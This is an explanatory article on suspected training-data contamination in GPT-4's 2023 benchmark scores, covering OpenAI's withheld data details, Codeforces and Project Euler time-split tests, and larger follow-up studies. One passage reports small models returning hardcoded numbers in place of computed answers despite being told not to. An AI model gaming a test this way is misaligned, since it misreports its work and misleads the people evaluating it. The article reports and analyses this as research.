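# Disputed GPT-4 benchmark results and suspected training-data contamination in 2023

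## What did OpenAI report about GPT-4, and what did it withhold?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a computer program that takes text and images as input and writes text in reply. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023. The 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which OpenAI published with the model, listed high scores on many tests, including a pass on a simulated bar exam, the test that American law graduates take before they can practise. It included almost no information about the text the model had learned from. Within days, outsiders began to suspect that this text had contained some of the test questions, and that GPT-4 had recalled some of the answers it seemed to work out.

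Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, described the release as another step in the heated competition among technology companies. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the model up to a cap, and software developers could join a waiting list. People outside the company could therefore query GPT-4 almost from the start, but they could not inspect its training data.

### How OpenAI trained the model

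Training had two main stages. In pre-training, the first and largest, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Given "The capital of France is", it should learn to rate "Paris" as very likely. OpenAI described the text for GPT-4 on its release page as a "web-scale corpus" of public and licensed data, which included correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

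Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text, so it may respond to an exam question with another exam question instead of an answer, as the text of an exam paper would. The second stage, post-training, makes the model's responses more useful. OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's replies and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe ...’*, that the company spent about six months on this stage.

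OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of its exams before and after RLHF, and the average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Some individual scores changed much more. The score on one microeconomics exam fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, while the score on a chemistry exam rose by more than eleven points. Still, the similar averages support OpenAI's view that the model's exam ability comes mainly from pre-training, so the pre-training data is the first place to look for the source of the scores.

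A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its training cutoff. The first GPT-4 had a cutoff of September 2021, so it should not know who won the football World Cup in December 2022. However, OpenAI noted that both training stages included a small amount of newer material.

### The headline scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. OpenAI ran GPT-4 on several standard benchmarks and on more than thirty exams and contests, most of them designed for people. Three results drew much of the attention.

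| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, its predecessor | Best language model from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (simulated) | 298 of 400, about the 90th percentile | 213 of 400, about the 10th percentile | not given |
| MMLU | 86.4% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 48.1% | 26.2% |

The bar exam percentile, which other researchers later disputed, was the easiest figure for the public to understand. The other two need some explanation.

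*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU benchmark, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. One of the easier questions asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 (the answer is 76). A harder one asks whether a salesman can recover damages after he ignores a "no trespassing" sign and sets off an explosive charge under a driveway. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Online workers with no special knowledge scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by guesswork, that experts would score about 89.8%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored within four points of the expert estimate.

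Students had gathered the MMLU questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing and graduate admission exams. GPT-4's training data also came partly from the public internet.

HumanEval tests programming with 164 problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote at OpenAI for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). For each problem, the model receives the first line of a short Python program and a description of what the program should do. In one problem, the program must add up the odd numbers in even positions in a list. The model writes the rest of the program, and a computer runs it against a set of checks, 7.7 per problem on average. An answer counts only if it passes every check.

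Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems from scratch because they had trained their own model on a large share of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, and GitHub already held solutions to many existing problems. They counted more than ten public collections of answers to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Writing new problems avoided this overlap at first, but the team published HumanEval on GitHub, solutions included, in the summer of 2021, shortly before GPT-4's training cutoff.

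GPT-4 did poorly on some tests. It got 2 out of 5 on both Advanced Placement English exams, and its rating on recent Codeforces contests put it in the bottom 5% of contestants. OpenAI ran the exams on the post-trained model, but the scores of 86.4% on MMLU and 67.0% on HumanEval came from the base model, which ChatGPT subscribers did not use.

### What OpenAI left out

In a short section on scope, OpenAI listed what it would not disclose:

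- the architecture, or internal design, including the model's size
- the hardware
- the training compute, meaning the total amount of calculation that went into training
- how the company had put together the dataset
- the training method

The list of withheld details ended with "or similar", which left room for more. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's compute even in the graphs on how well it could predict GPT-4's performance from smaller models. Compute is the central quantity in such predictions, but the graphs use a scale on which GPT-4's compute equals 1.

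OpenAI did disclose some facts about the data. It confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that its training data was partly public and partly licensed. It had deliberately included practice material from two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM-8K, and advised readers to keep this in mind when interpreting the GSM-8K score. It also found that parts of another benchmark, BIG-bench, had been included by accident, and dropped BIG-bench from the results. It acknowledged that a minority of the exam problems had been in the training data, though this appeared from its own tables to have had little effect on the scores. These disclosures were useful, and some meant giving up a result OpenAI could have advertised, but readers had to take them all on trust.

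OpenAI had disclosed more about the training data for an earlier model. In 2021, Chen and colleagues reported that they had collected the data from 54 million public GitHub repositories in May 2020. They also described which kinds of file they removed and reported that 159 gigabytes remained. OpenAI published no comparable description for GPT-4.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the change: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Kahn that the secrecy was primarily about competition, and that safety would become a stronger reason as models grew more capable. He said much the same to Vincent in the Verge article *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He added that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the model's size. Critics suspected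 another motive. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, pointed out that hidden data makes it harder for writers and artists to sue over the use of their work. When Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the training data, Sutskever did not reply.

The competitive argument is plausible for a training recipe that rivals could copy, but weaker for narrower information, such as whether a given exam paper was in the training data. OpenAI did publish some figures of that kind.

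OpenAI also said it was committed to independent auditing of its technology and planned to share further technical details with "additional third parties". Those third parties were to advise the company on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI did not ask them to check the test scores, and it gave no names or dates. It did release Evals, a free software kit for running tests on its models. Outsiders could use Evals to measure how often GPT-4 got a question right, but not to find out whether the question had been in its training data.

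In May 2024, the Foundation Model Transparency Index's *OpenAI* (2024) page, from Stanford University, still gave GPT-4 a score of 0 for disclosing even the size of its training data. For newer models, OpenAI now publishes summaries of the types and quantities of training data under the European Union's AI Act, including *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That information does not show whether the training data included a particular test question.

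### Early reactions

Many researchers objected at once, for different reasons. Schmidt, who worked at the data company Nomic AI, was mainly concerned about bias. He argued that without the data, nobody could judge where the model should not be used. Others focused on the scores. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face said in Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* that she found it hard to rely on "results that I can't verify or replicate". William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that a company has every right to protect its product, but he objected to a document that looked like research and gave readers no way to validate its benchmarks. Jess Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but that such decisions should not rest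 with individual companies.

### Why the training data matters for a score

Luccioni's and Falcon's complaint applies to science in general, but it matters especially for language models. A model can get a correct answer by working the problem out or by reproducing an answer from its training data, and the output can look the same either way.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Suppose a tutoring website posts a bar exam question with its answer, and a copy of that page ends up in the pre-training data. The question is then contaminated for that model, even if the website changed the names of the people in it. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce material from its training data, exactly or nearly. Narayanan and Kapoor's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023) gives an example. Given only the title of a Codeforces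 problem, GPT-4 produced a link to the contest in which the problem had appeared, with the round number off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so the link must have come from training.

Contamination does not always lead to memorisation. A model may train on a page once, among billions, and retain nothing useful from it. Many cases fall in between, with the model recalling the outline of a solution and filling in the rest.

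Simple arithmetic shows what this does to a score. Let *c* be the share of test questions that were in the training data, *s* the model's accuracy on those questions, and *u* its accuracy on the others. The overall score is then

score = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

Suppose 30 of 100 questions were in the training data, and the model gets all 30 right and solves half of the other 70, for a score of 65%. A second model that had seen none of the questions and solved 65 of them would get the same score but do much better on next year's exam. The published figure is the overall score, but for most purposes people want *u*, the share of unseen questions the model solves, because lawyers and programmers mostly deal with problems that are new in their details.

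Someone with the training data can search it for the test questions, estimate *c*, and score the questions that appear in the data separately from those that don't. This is the only direct way to tell recall from reasoning. The model cannot have recalled a question that is absent from the data in any form. The method is still imperfect, because the model may have worked out the answer to a question that is present.

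In March 2023 only OpenAI could run that search. Everyone else had to look for indirect signs. The most promising was the date of a question, since a model cannot recall a question written after its training data ended. Codeforces dates every contest, and the programmer Horace He soon reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of the recent ones he tried.

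## What did outsiders find when they gave GPT-4 old and new Codeforces problems?

Codeforces gives each problem a date and a difficulty rating, so Horace He could compare old problems with new ones that looked equally easy.

### How Codeforces works

Codeforces has released contest problems since 2010. In each contest, or round, all entrants receive the same small set of new problems and write programs to solve them. In one of the easiest, "Watermelon", the program must determine whether a watermelon of a given weight can be split into two parts that each weigh an even number of kilos. This is possible if the weight is even and more than 2. Almost no entrants solve the hardest problems.

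Codeforces runs each program on test cases, which pair an input with the correct output. Contestants can see a few of them in the problem description, but the rest stay secret during the contest. Afterwards the site publishes the test cases and every contestant's solutions, as Roberts, Thakur and colleagues explain in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023). GPT-4's training data could therefore contain many correct solutions to an old problem, but it should contain almost nothing about a problem that appeared after the training cutoff of September 2021.

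A Codeforces rating is a number that ranks contestants. It works like the Elo ratings of chess players: a contestant who does better than expected gains points, and one who does worse loses them. The site's founder, who posts there as MikeMirzayanov, later put problems on the same scale. In a typical round, a contestant has about a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own, and about a 75% chance if the problem's rating is 200 points lower. The standard Elo formula gives almost exactly these figures:

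chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *r*)/400))

Here *r* is the contestant's rating and *d* is the problem's. If the two are equal, the exponent is 0 and the chance is 1/2. If *d* is 200 points below *r*, the chance is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%.

### Twenty easy problems

In March 2023, Horace He gave GPT-4 some of the easiest problems on Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. He announced the result in a tweet, which Roberts and colleagues cite, and wrote that he suspected contamination had influenced GPT-4's performance, at least on Codeforces. He thought the split "strongly points to contamination".

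This was a small time-split test, which compares a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. The score on recent problems is an estimate of *u*, the model's accuracy on questions it has not seen.

Twenty problems may sound like too few to show anything, but so complete a split is very unlikely to be luck. Suppose that the old and new problems were equally solvable for GPT-4. It solved ten of the twenty, and the number of ways to pick ten problems out of twenty is

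20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

If age made no difference, GPT-4 was equally likely to solve any of these sets of ten. Only one set contains all ten old problems, so the chance of He's result was 1 in 184,756, or about 0.0005%. Multiplying the chances that each solved problem in turn is old (10/20, then 9/19, and so on down to 1/11) gives the same figure.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. A model that could solve a quarter of recent easy problems would still fail ten in a row about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056), and one that could solve a tenth of them would fail ten in a row about 35% of the time. He's result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 did worse on recent problems, but not that it could solve none of them.

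### Other possible explanations

The calculation applies only if He chose the problems fairly, and he did not say in his opening tweet how he picked them. If he had tried fifty problems and posted only the twenty with the most striking results, the odds of 1 in 184,756 would be meaningless. There is no sign that he did this, but a subtler bias is possible. The old problems that come to mind first tend to be famous ones such as "Watermelon", and beginners have posted solutions to those all over the internet. A sample of famous problems would therefore overstate how well GPT-4 did on typical old problems.

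The old and new problems may also have differed in difficulty. Codeforces calculates a problem's rating from the results of the people who tried it. In a later post, MikeMirzayanov acknowledged that complex problems in Division 3 rounds, which are meant for weaker contestants, were often rated too high, mainly because strong contestants who took part unofficially skipped those problems and the calculation counted this against them. The error affected the easiest problems less, but it shows that a rating depends partly on who takes part.

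Problems that are equally easy for people can also differ in difficulty for a language model. Newer problems might have longer stories or more complicated inputs, for example. In the much larger collection that Roberts and colleagues later assembled, the median input in the visible test cases was 18 characters long for problems from before GPT-4's cutoff and 38 for later ones. In slides for *To the Cutoff... and Beyond* (2024), the published version of the study, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues accepted that Codeforces problems had changed in many ways that were hard to disentangle. They still thought the effect on GPT-4 was too large for such changes to overturn their conclusion.

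Even a fair comparison of equally hard problems could not show what GPT-4 had remembered. It might have reproduced whole programs, or it might have remembered only the trick that makes each problem easy and written the programs itself. The second ability is more useful to a working programmer, but either would produce a score of ten out of ten.

### A break within one week

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* made He's result more widely known, ran their own test, which addresses some of these doubts. They gave GPT-4 easy Codeforces problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September.

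He had compared problems from before 2021 with recent ones, and the style of the problems could have changed in between. It is unlikely to have changed much in a week. The break also came in the month that OpenAI gave as the training cutoff. If modern problems were simply harder for GPT-4, there would be no reason for its success to stop just then.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not give any counts, which weakens this test. "Regularly" could mean six times out of ten or nine, and there are few easy problems from the weeks around the cutoff. The sharpness of the break is also a little surprising. A problem from August 2021 had been online for only a few weeks when the training data ended, so its solutions should have been copied fewer times than those to a problem from 2015. If memorisation depends on the number of copies, GPT-4's success should have declined gradually during 2021 before it stopped.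 A month-by-month count of solved problems would show whether it did.

They also found that GPT-4, given only a problem's title, could produce a link to its contest, which shows that it had memorised something about these problems. But it might have remembered where a problem appeared and still had to work out the answer. The break in September 2021 is the reason to think that memorisation helped GPT-4 solve them.

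### Answers without calculation

A second site, Project Euler, provided a clearer example. It has published mathematical puzzles since 2001, and most have a single number as the answer. One early puzzle asks for the sum of all the prime numbers below two million, a twelve-digit number that people are supposed to find by writing a short program. The site checks the number they submit but publishes no official solutions, although many people have posted their own online.

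In 2023, Chris Cundy published a blog post titled *GPT-4 memorizes Project Euler numerical solutions*, which Roberts and colleagues credit, along with He's tweets, as an early report of contamination in GPT-4. Cundy's finding is much less ambiguous than the Codeforces results. GPT-4 may have either remembered or worked out a correct program for an easy contest problem, but a model that gives the twelve-digit sum of 148,933 primes without running any code has almost certainly remembered the number.

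When Roberts and colleagues later asked GPT-4 for Project Euler answers alone, with no program, it got some of the older ones right and none of the 72 from after its cutoff. A model that cannot calculate the answers would be expected to fail, so the correct ones suggest memorisation even without a comparison by date.

Some newer models still do this occasionally. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) asked three small models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, to write programs for 992 Project Euler problems. They told the models not to put known answers into the code, but some programs returned a fixed number instead of calculating one. Of 1,843 such numbers, only 92 (5.0%) matched the published answer, and the models had made up the rest. But with one version of the instructions, GPT-5.4 mini returned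 16 fixed numbers, and 15 were right. The models may have worked out a few of the matching answers before writing the code, but Adikari and Herath treat a match as a sign of recall.

### OpenAI's own Codeforces score

OpenAI used recent contests to calculate the Codeforces rating in its technical report, so these findings don't mean that contamination inflated it. GPT-4's rating was 392, below the 5th percentile of contestants. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in the post that reported their own tests. The poor rating agrees with He's finding that GPT-4 failed on recent problems.

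OpenAI described the method in an appendix. It tested the model on ten recent contests with about six problems each and allowed ten attempts at each problem. Rating a contestant with no history is awkward, so OpenAI adjusted the model's rating repeatedly, as if the model kept entering the same contest and getting the same result, until the rating stopped changing.

Suppose the model starts at 1000 and solves only what a contestant rated 700 would be expected to solve. Its rating falls with each adjustment until it reaches about 700, where the result matches the expectation. If the model solves nothing, its rating falls to 0. OpenAI simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the final ratings across all ten contests.

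GPT-4 performed at a beginner's level. It sometimes solved a problem or two, but in about half of the simulations it solved none and got a rating of 0. Its average rating was 392, so the other half must have averaged about 784. Its best rating for a single contest was about 1300. GPT-3.5 did worse, with an average of 260 and a best contest of about 1000.

OpenAI did not name the ten contests, so readers could not repeat the calculation or confirm that all the problems dated from after the cutoff. But contamination would normally raise a score, and this one was near the bottom of the scale.

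An anonymous Codeforces user also entered live contests with programs written by OpenAI's models. *GPT-4 Rating* (cf_chat_gpt, 2023) reported the results of nine contests, the first three with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and the last six with GPT-4. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The account's rating peaked at 797. Only six programs passed, four of them in two Division 4 contests, the site's easiest kind. The models solved one problem across six Division 2 contests.

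The user also helped a good deal, asking for four or five new attempts per problem on average, suggesting approaches and passing back error messages. On the other hand, nine more programs passed the first tests but failed later because they ran too slowly. The user took this as a sign that GPT-4 could often understand a new problem and find a crude solution, even when it could not find a fast one. The results cover few contests and a mixture of models, so they are only a rough check on OpenAI's figure. They suggest that GPT-4's ability on new problems was low but not zero.

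Later models have been rated far higher than GPT-4's 392. In *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, raoxj (December 2024) discussed a reported rating of 2727 for OpenAI's o3 and complained that very little detail was available on how OpenAI had calculated it.

### Scores that nobody could sort by date

Horace He's result raised more doubt about GPT-4's scores on other benchmarks than about its Codeforces score. If GPT-4 had relied on memory for easy programming problems, it might have done the same for bar exam questions or for MMLU. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it unlikely that OpenAI had avoided contamination in its other benchmarks. They could not test this by date, because they knew of no clear way to separate the questions into old and new.

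MMLU and HumanEval have no newer questions to compare with the old ones, because their creators released each full set at once, before GPT-4's training cutoff.

Some of the exams in OpenAI's results have a year attached, but comparing scores across different subjects is a poor test of He's pattern. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 1% on the semifinal of the 2020 USA Biology Olympiad and between the 6th and 12th percentiles on the 2022 AMC 10, a mathematics contest for American school pupils. The higher score on the older exam fits the pattern, but GPT-4 could easily have been better at biology than at mathematics. A time-split test needs old and new questions of the same kind, which Codeforces had and most exams did not.

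Horace He's result was a good reason to suspect GPT-4's scores on other tests, but the size of the Codeforces gap doesn't show how much to lower them. Codeforces makes every contestant's solution public, so an easy problem may have thousands of correct answers online. A question from a medical practice paper may appear on one obscure page, or only in a book.

When questions have no dates, testers can instead reword one and see whether the model still gets it right. Narayanan and Kapoor cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who altered some details of a business school exam question in a way that would not have fooled a person. ChatGPT got the altered question wrong, but the version she used ran on GPT-3.5. A reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's post that GPT-4 had answered Mitchell's prompt correctly every time in a brief trial.

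## Did larger studies show that GPT-4 had memorised old problems?

Horace He's twenty problems showed a gap, but not its size or cause. Two research teams repeated the comparison on a much larger scale before the end of 2023. Roberts and colleagues, most of them at the company Abacus.AI, also checked whether GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared more often online, as it would if memorisation was helping.

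### Eight thousand problems

Roberts and colleagues collected every Codeforces problem up to 6 June 2023 and removed unsuitable ones, such as those with no English version. This left 6,738 problems from before GPT-4's training cutoff and 1,378 from after it. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote one program for each problem, and the team ran the programs on the site's test cases.

They gave partial credit, so a program that produced the right output in 12 of 40 test cases scored 30%, although it would have earned nothing in a contest. By this measure, GPT-4's pass rate was 37% on the older problems and 16% on the newer ones, compared with 27% and 13% for GPT-3.5.

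The team could not count how often each problem appeared in GPT-4's training data, so they used GitHub as a stand-in. In July 2023 they gathered all public repositories that mentioned Codeforces and counted how many times each problem's name or number appeared. A problem with thousands of mentions on GitHub probably appeared many times in the training data too.

This count is rough because it includes mentions from after September 2021, which are unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data, and excludes solutions that don't name the problem. It may also include unrelated uses of a title like "Garland".

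### What the odds ratios mean

Roberts and colleagues reported their results as odds ratios. If the chance of passing a test case is *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). A 37% chance means odds of 0.37 / 0.63, or about 0.59. An odds ratio is the odds in one situation divided by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference and a ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high.

The team fitted this equation to the older and newer problems:

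ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(difficulty) + *c* × ln(GitHub mentions)

The equation includes difficulty, measured by the problem's Codeforces rating, because easy problems may attract more solutions on GitHub, and GPT-4 would do better on them even without any memory of them. The number *c* then describes the effect of mentions among equally difficult problems. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of *c* gives the odds ratio for an increase of one log unit, or about 2.7 times as many mentions.

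| Model and site | Odds ratio per log unit of mentions, before the cutoff (95% interval) | After the cutoff (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5, Codeforces | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.478 (1.131 to 1.949) | no estimate possible |

GPT-4 did slightly better on older Codeforces problems that had more mentions, but mentions made no difference among the newer ones. This pattern is a more specific sign of memorisation than a fall in the pass rate. If popular problems were just clearer, or closer to textbook exercises, than their ratings suggest, GPT-4 would also do better on the popular ones from after the cutoff.

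Roberts and colleagues set out their criteria for contamination in slides for a conference talk. Mentions of a problem had to improve a model's odds of solving it for problems from before the cutoff, but not for later ones, and ideally the two odds ratios would differ by more than chance could explain. On Codeforces, GPT-4 met the full standard, but GPT-3.5 did not because its two confidence intervals overlap. The researchers reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study, which had 6,693 older problems and an odds ratio of 1.044 for GPT-4.

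### How large is the effect?

For Codeforces, the effect of extra mentions is small. If GPT-4 has a 37% chance of passing a test case on an older problem, 2.7 times as many mentions would multiply the odds by 1.045, from 0.587 to 0.614, and raise the chance to 38%. A thousand times as many mentions, an increase of about 6.9 log units, would multiply the odds by 1.045^6.9, or about 1.36, and raise the chance to 44%.

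Difficulty mattered far more. Among the older problems, doubling a problem's rating, for example from 800 to 1600, cut the odds by a factor of about 5.6.

The number of GitHub mentions also cannot account for the fall from 37% to 16% at the cutoff, which reduced the odds to about a third. At an odds ratio of 1.045 per log unit, a problem would need more than a hundred billion times as many mentions to make up that difference. Memorisation could still be the cause, since the first few copies of a solution may help a model much more than the next thousand, and a rough count of exposure tends to make a real effect look smaller than it is. But the link with GitHub is better evidence that memorisation played some part than of how large that part was.

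The intervals for Codeforces are also too narrow. The regression treats each test case as a separate trial, but a program that passes one test case is likely to pass the next. Some problems have more than 500 test cases, and these contain much less information than 500 separate problems would. The difference between 1.045 and 1.000 is therefore less certain than it appears in the table. The team released its raw results, so others can repeat the analysis with one result per problem.

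Project Euler does not have this flaw, because each puzzle has a single answer. The effect was also much larger there, with the odds of a correct answer about 2.5 times as high for puzzles with ten times as many mentions. GPT-4 solved none of the puzzles published after the cutoff, so its results on them did not vary and could not be used to estimate an effect of mentions.

### A steeper fall under stricter scoring

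In December 2023, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) published a second large comparison on Codeforces. Most of them worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. They reported acceptance rates, which are much closer to success in a real contest because Codeforces accepts a program only if it passes every test case.

| Difficulty | GPT-4's acceptance rate before September 2021 | After September 2021 |
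|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81.42% | 11.73% |
| Medium | 43.72% | 0% |
| Hard | 11.41% | 0% |

If GPT-4 solves 81.42% of older easy problems and 11.73% of newer ones, it would solve all ten of He's older problems about 13% of the time (0.8142^10) and fail all ten of his newer ones about 29% of the time (0.8827^10). Both would happen together about 4% of the time. A more typical result would have been eight older problems solved and one newer one. He was therefore somewhat lucky to get such a clean split, although he used some of the easiest problems, on which GPT-4 may have done better than 81%. The larger study confirms that the gap was real and shows that GPT-4 could solve a small share of new problems.

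The strict scoring also helps to explain why Huang and colleagues found no success on newer medium and hard problems, while GPT-4 still had a pass rate of 16% in the study by Roberts and colleagues, which gave partial credit. Roberts and colleagues also left out test cases that were too long for the Codeforces website to display in full, and slow programs fail on those cases. Two of the GPT-4 programs they printed, for newer problems rated 2000 and 2800, passed every test case they used. Both programs simply try every possible pair or stretch of numbers, which would take far too long on the large inputs of a real contest.

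### Were the newer problems different?

A time-split test relies on the older and newer problems differing only in whether they could have been in the model's training data. Anything else that changed over the years is a confounder, meaning that it could also explain the gap in scores.

Roberts and colleagues checked whether the mix of difficulty ratings differed between the older and newer problems. They divided the ratings into four groups and ran a chi-squared test, which measures how far counts depart from those expected. The result was 0.073, far from significant, and they found this reassuring.

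The chi-squared test was faulty because it used each group's share of the problems instead of the number of problems. A chi-squared value grows with sample size, so using shares is like testing a single problem. With the 1,378 newer problems, the value would be about 0.073 × 1,378 = 101, far above the significance threshold of about 7.8. The mix of difficulty almost certainly changed, by roughly seven percentage points in a typical group.

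However, this change cannot explain the main results. The team's equation adjusts for difficulty, and Huang and colleagues compared easy problems with other easy problems and found that GPT-4's acceptance rate fell by about 70 percentage points.

A change in format is harder to dismiss, and may explain some of the fall in partial scores from 37% to 16%. Newer Codeforces problems often put several small cases into one input, and a program has to get all of them right to pass that test case. Roberts and colleagues printed GPT-4's programs for 16 problems, and four of the eight newer ones work this way, while none of the eight older ones do. The sample is small, but the difference would fit the team's finding that typical inputs had become longer. This format would lower partial scores even for a model with no memory of any problem. Acceptance rates should fall much less because a program needs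 to get every case right under either format.

Newer problems also had less time to collect public solutions, which could explain a gradual decline among problems from the last year or two before the cutoff. It does not explain a sudden fall unless the training data also stopped at that point. Huang and colleagues described the fall after September 2021 as a cliff that appeared at every difficulty level and in every problem type, and Narayanan and Kapoor had found a break within a single week of that month.

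GPT-4 might also have gained general skill from thousands of similar problems without memorising any particular one. This is a good explanation for the 11.73% of newer easy problems that it solved, but a poor one for the 81.42% of older ones. Easy problems in October 2021 were much like those in August, so general skill should have carried over to the next month's contests, but very little of it did.

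Neither study can rule out the middle possibility that GPT-4 remembered only the trick behind an old problem. This would produce the same sudden fall and would still depend on GPT-4 having seen the problem.

### Did models with later cutoffs fall at the same point?

If newer problems were harder for language models, every model should score lower on those published after September 2021, whereas contamination should lower each model's score on problems published after its own training cutoff.

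Huang and colleagues made this comparison with two models that anyone can download: CodeLlama, from Meta, and DeepSeek-Coder, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-Coder's training data ran until early 2023, so it could include problems published in the year or more after GPT-4's September 2021 cutoff. DeepSeek-Coder's acceptance rate fell from 22.67% on problems from before that cutoff to 12.50% on later ones, while GPT-4's fell from 73.19% to 11.53%.

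DeepSeek-Coder's score therefore fell by almost half at a date unrelated to its own training. Probably either the newer problems were harder for models or fewer solutions to them were available. Some of GPT-4's fall probably has the same causes.

By a rough calculation, most of the fall in GPT-4's acceptance rate on newer problems was specific to GPT-4. DeepSeek-Coder's odds of success fell by a factor of about 2, from 0.293 to 0.143. If GPT-4's odds had fallen by the same factor, from 2.73 to 1.33, its acceptance rate on newer problems would have been about 57%. If its acceptance rate had instead fallen in the same proportion as DeepSeek-Coder's, it would have been about 40%. The actual rate was 11.53%, far below both estimates.

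The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek-Coder scored less than a third as high as GPT-4 on the older problems, and a weak model may respond differently to a change in style. Still, it slightly outscored GPT-4 on the newer problems. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek-Coder had trained on solutions to many of those newer problems and GPT-4 had not.

Huang and colleagues also found drops at March 2023, much closer to the end of DeepSeek-Coder's training data. This is the pattern expected from contamination, although few months of problems remained after that date.

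CodeLlama is less useful as a check. Roberts and colleagues tried one version of it on more than 3,400 randomly chosen problems, and its pass rate was below 1% on those from both before and after GPT-4's cutoff, so it had almost no room to show a drop. Their other comparison, with Google's Code Bison, was also limited. They assumed a cutoff of February 2023 for that model, which left only 217 newer problems, too few for a firm conclusion.

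Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 with a training cutoff of April 2023, beat the original on problems from September 2021 to April 2023. Its training data covered those months, but the original's did not. This result supports contamination but doesn't prove it, because GPT-4 Turbo may also have been better at programming in general.

### Results that fit recall poorly

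Roberts and colleagues tested memory more directly by giving GPT-4 a problem's number and asking for its title. If GPT-4 had memorised the problems, it should have done best on those with the most mentions, but the odds ratio for mentions did not differ clearly from 1 either before the cutoff (1.010) or after it (1.005).

The test seems to have measured something other than memorisation. For a problem rated about 1720, the fitted equation gives GPT-4 about a 27% chance of getting each word of the title right if the problem is from before the cutoff, and about a 25% chance if it is from after. GPT-4 should have known hardly any titles from after its cutoff, so it must have got most of those words right some other way, perhaps by guessing common words such as "and" or "the". If guessing also produced most of the correct words for older problems, the lack of a link with GitHub is only weak evidence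 against memorisation.

The team also asked GPT-4 for each problem's tags, the Codeforces labels for topics such as "graphs" and for the difficulty rating. GPT-4 again did no better on problems with more mentions, but its success with tags fell at the cutoff. For a problem rated about 1720, the team's equation gives a success rate of about 37% per word before the cutoff and 20% after it. This is consistent with GPT-4 having some memory of the older problems, perhaps from the Codeforces site itself, since people who copy a problem to GitHub may leave out its tags.

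GPT-4's failures on older hard problems are stronger evidence against the idea that it simply recalled answers. Codeforces had published contestants' solutions to those problems, yet GPT-4 solved only 11.41% of them. If it could look up answers in its training data, it should have done much better. Hard problems have longer solutions, which leave more room for error, and fewer people solve them, so a model has fewer solutions to memorise. Still, the low score shows that GPT-4 often failed to solve a problem even when solutions were public.

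Roberts and colleagues noted that GPT-4, much like human programmers, did worse on harder problems, whether they were published before or after its training cutoff. They concluded that contamination influenced its performance but did not wholly determine it.

### Had GPT-4 seen the problems, copied the answers or failed to reason?

People who cited these studies could draw three different conclusions from them, and the evidence for each is very different.

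The evidence that GPT-4 had seen many of the older problems is strong. Its scores fell sharply on problems published after September 2021, the training cutoff OpenAI had announced, and they fell much further than DeepSeek-Coder's. GPT-4 was more likely to solve problems that were mentioned more often on GitHub, but only if they were published before the cutoff. An explanation without contamination would require a change in Codeforces in September 2021 that affected GPT-4 far more than DeepSeek-Coder and removed the advantage of popular problems.

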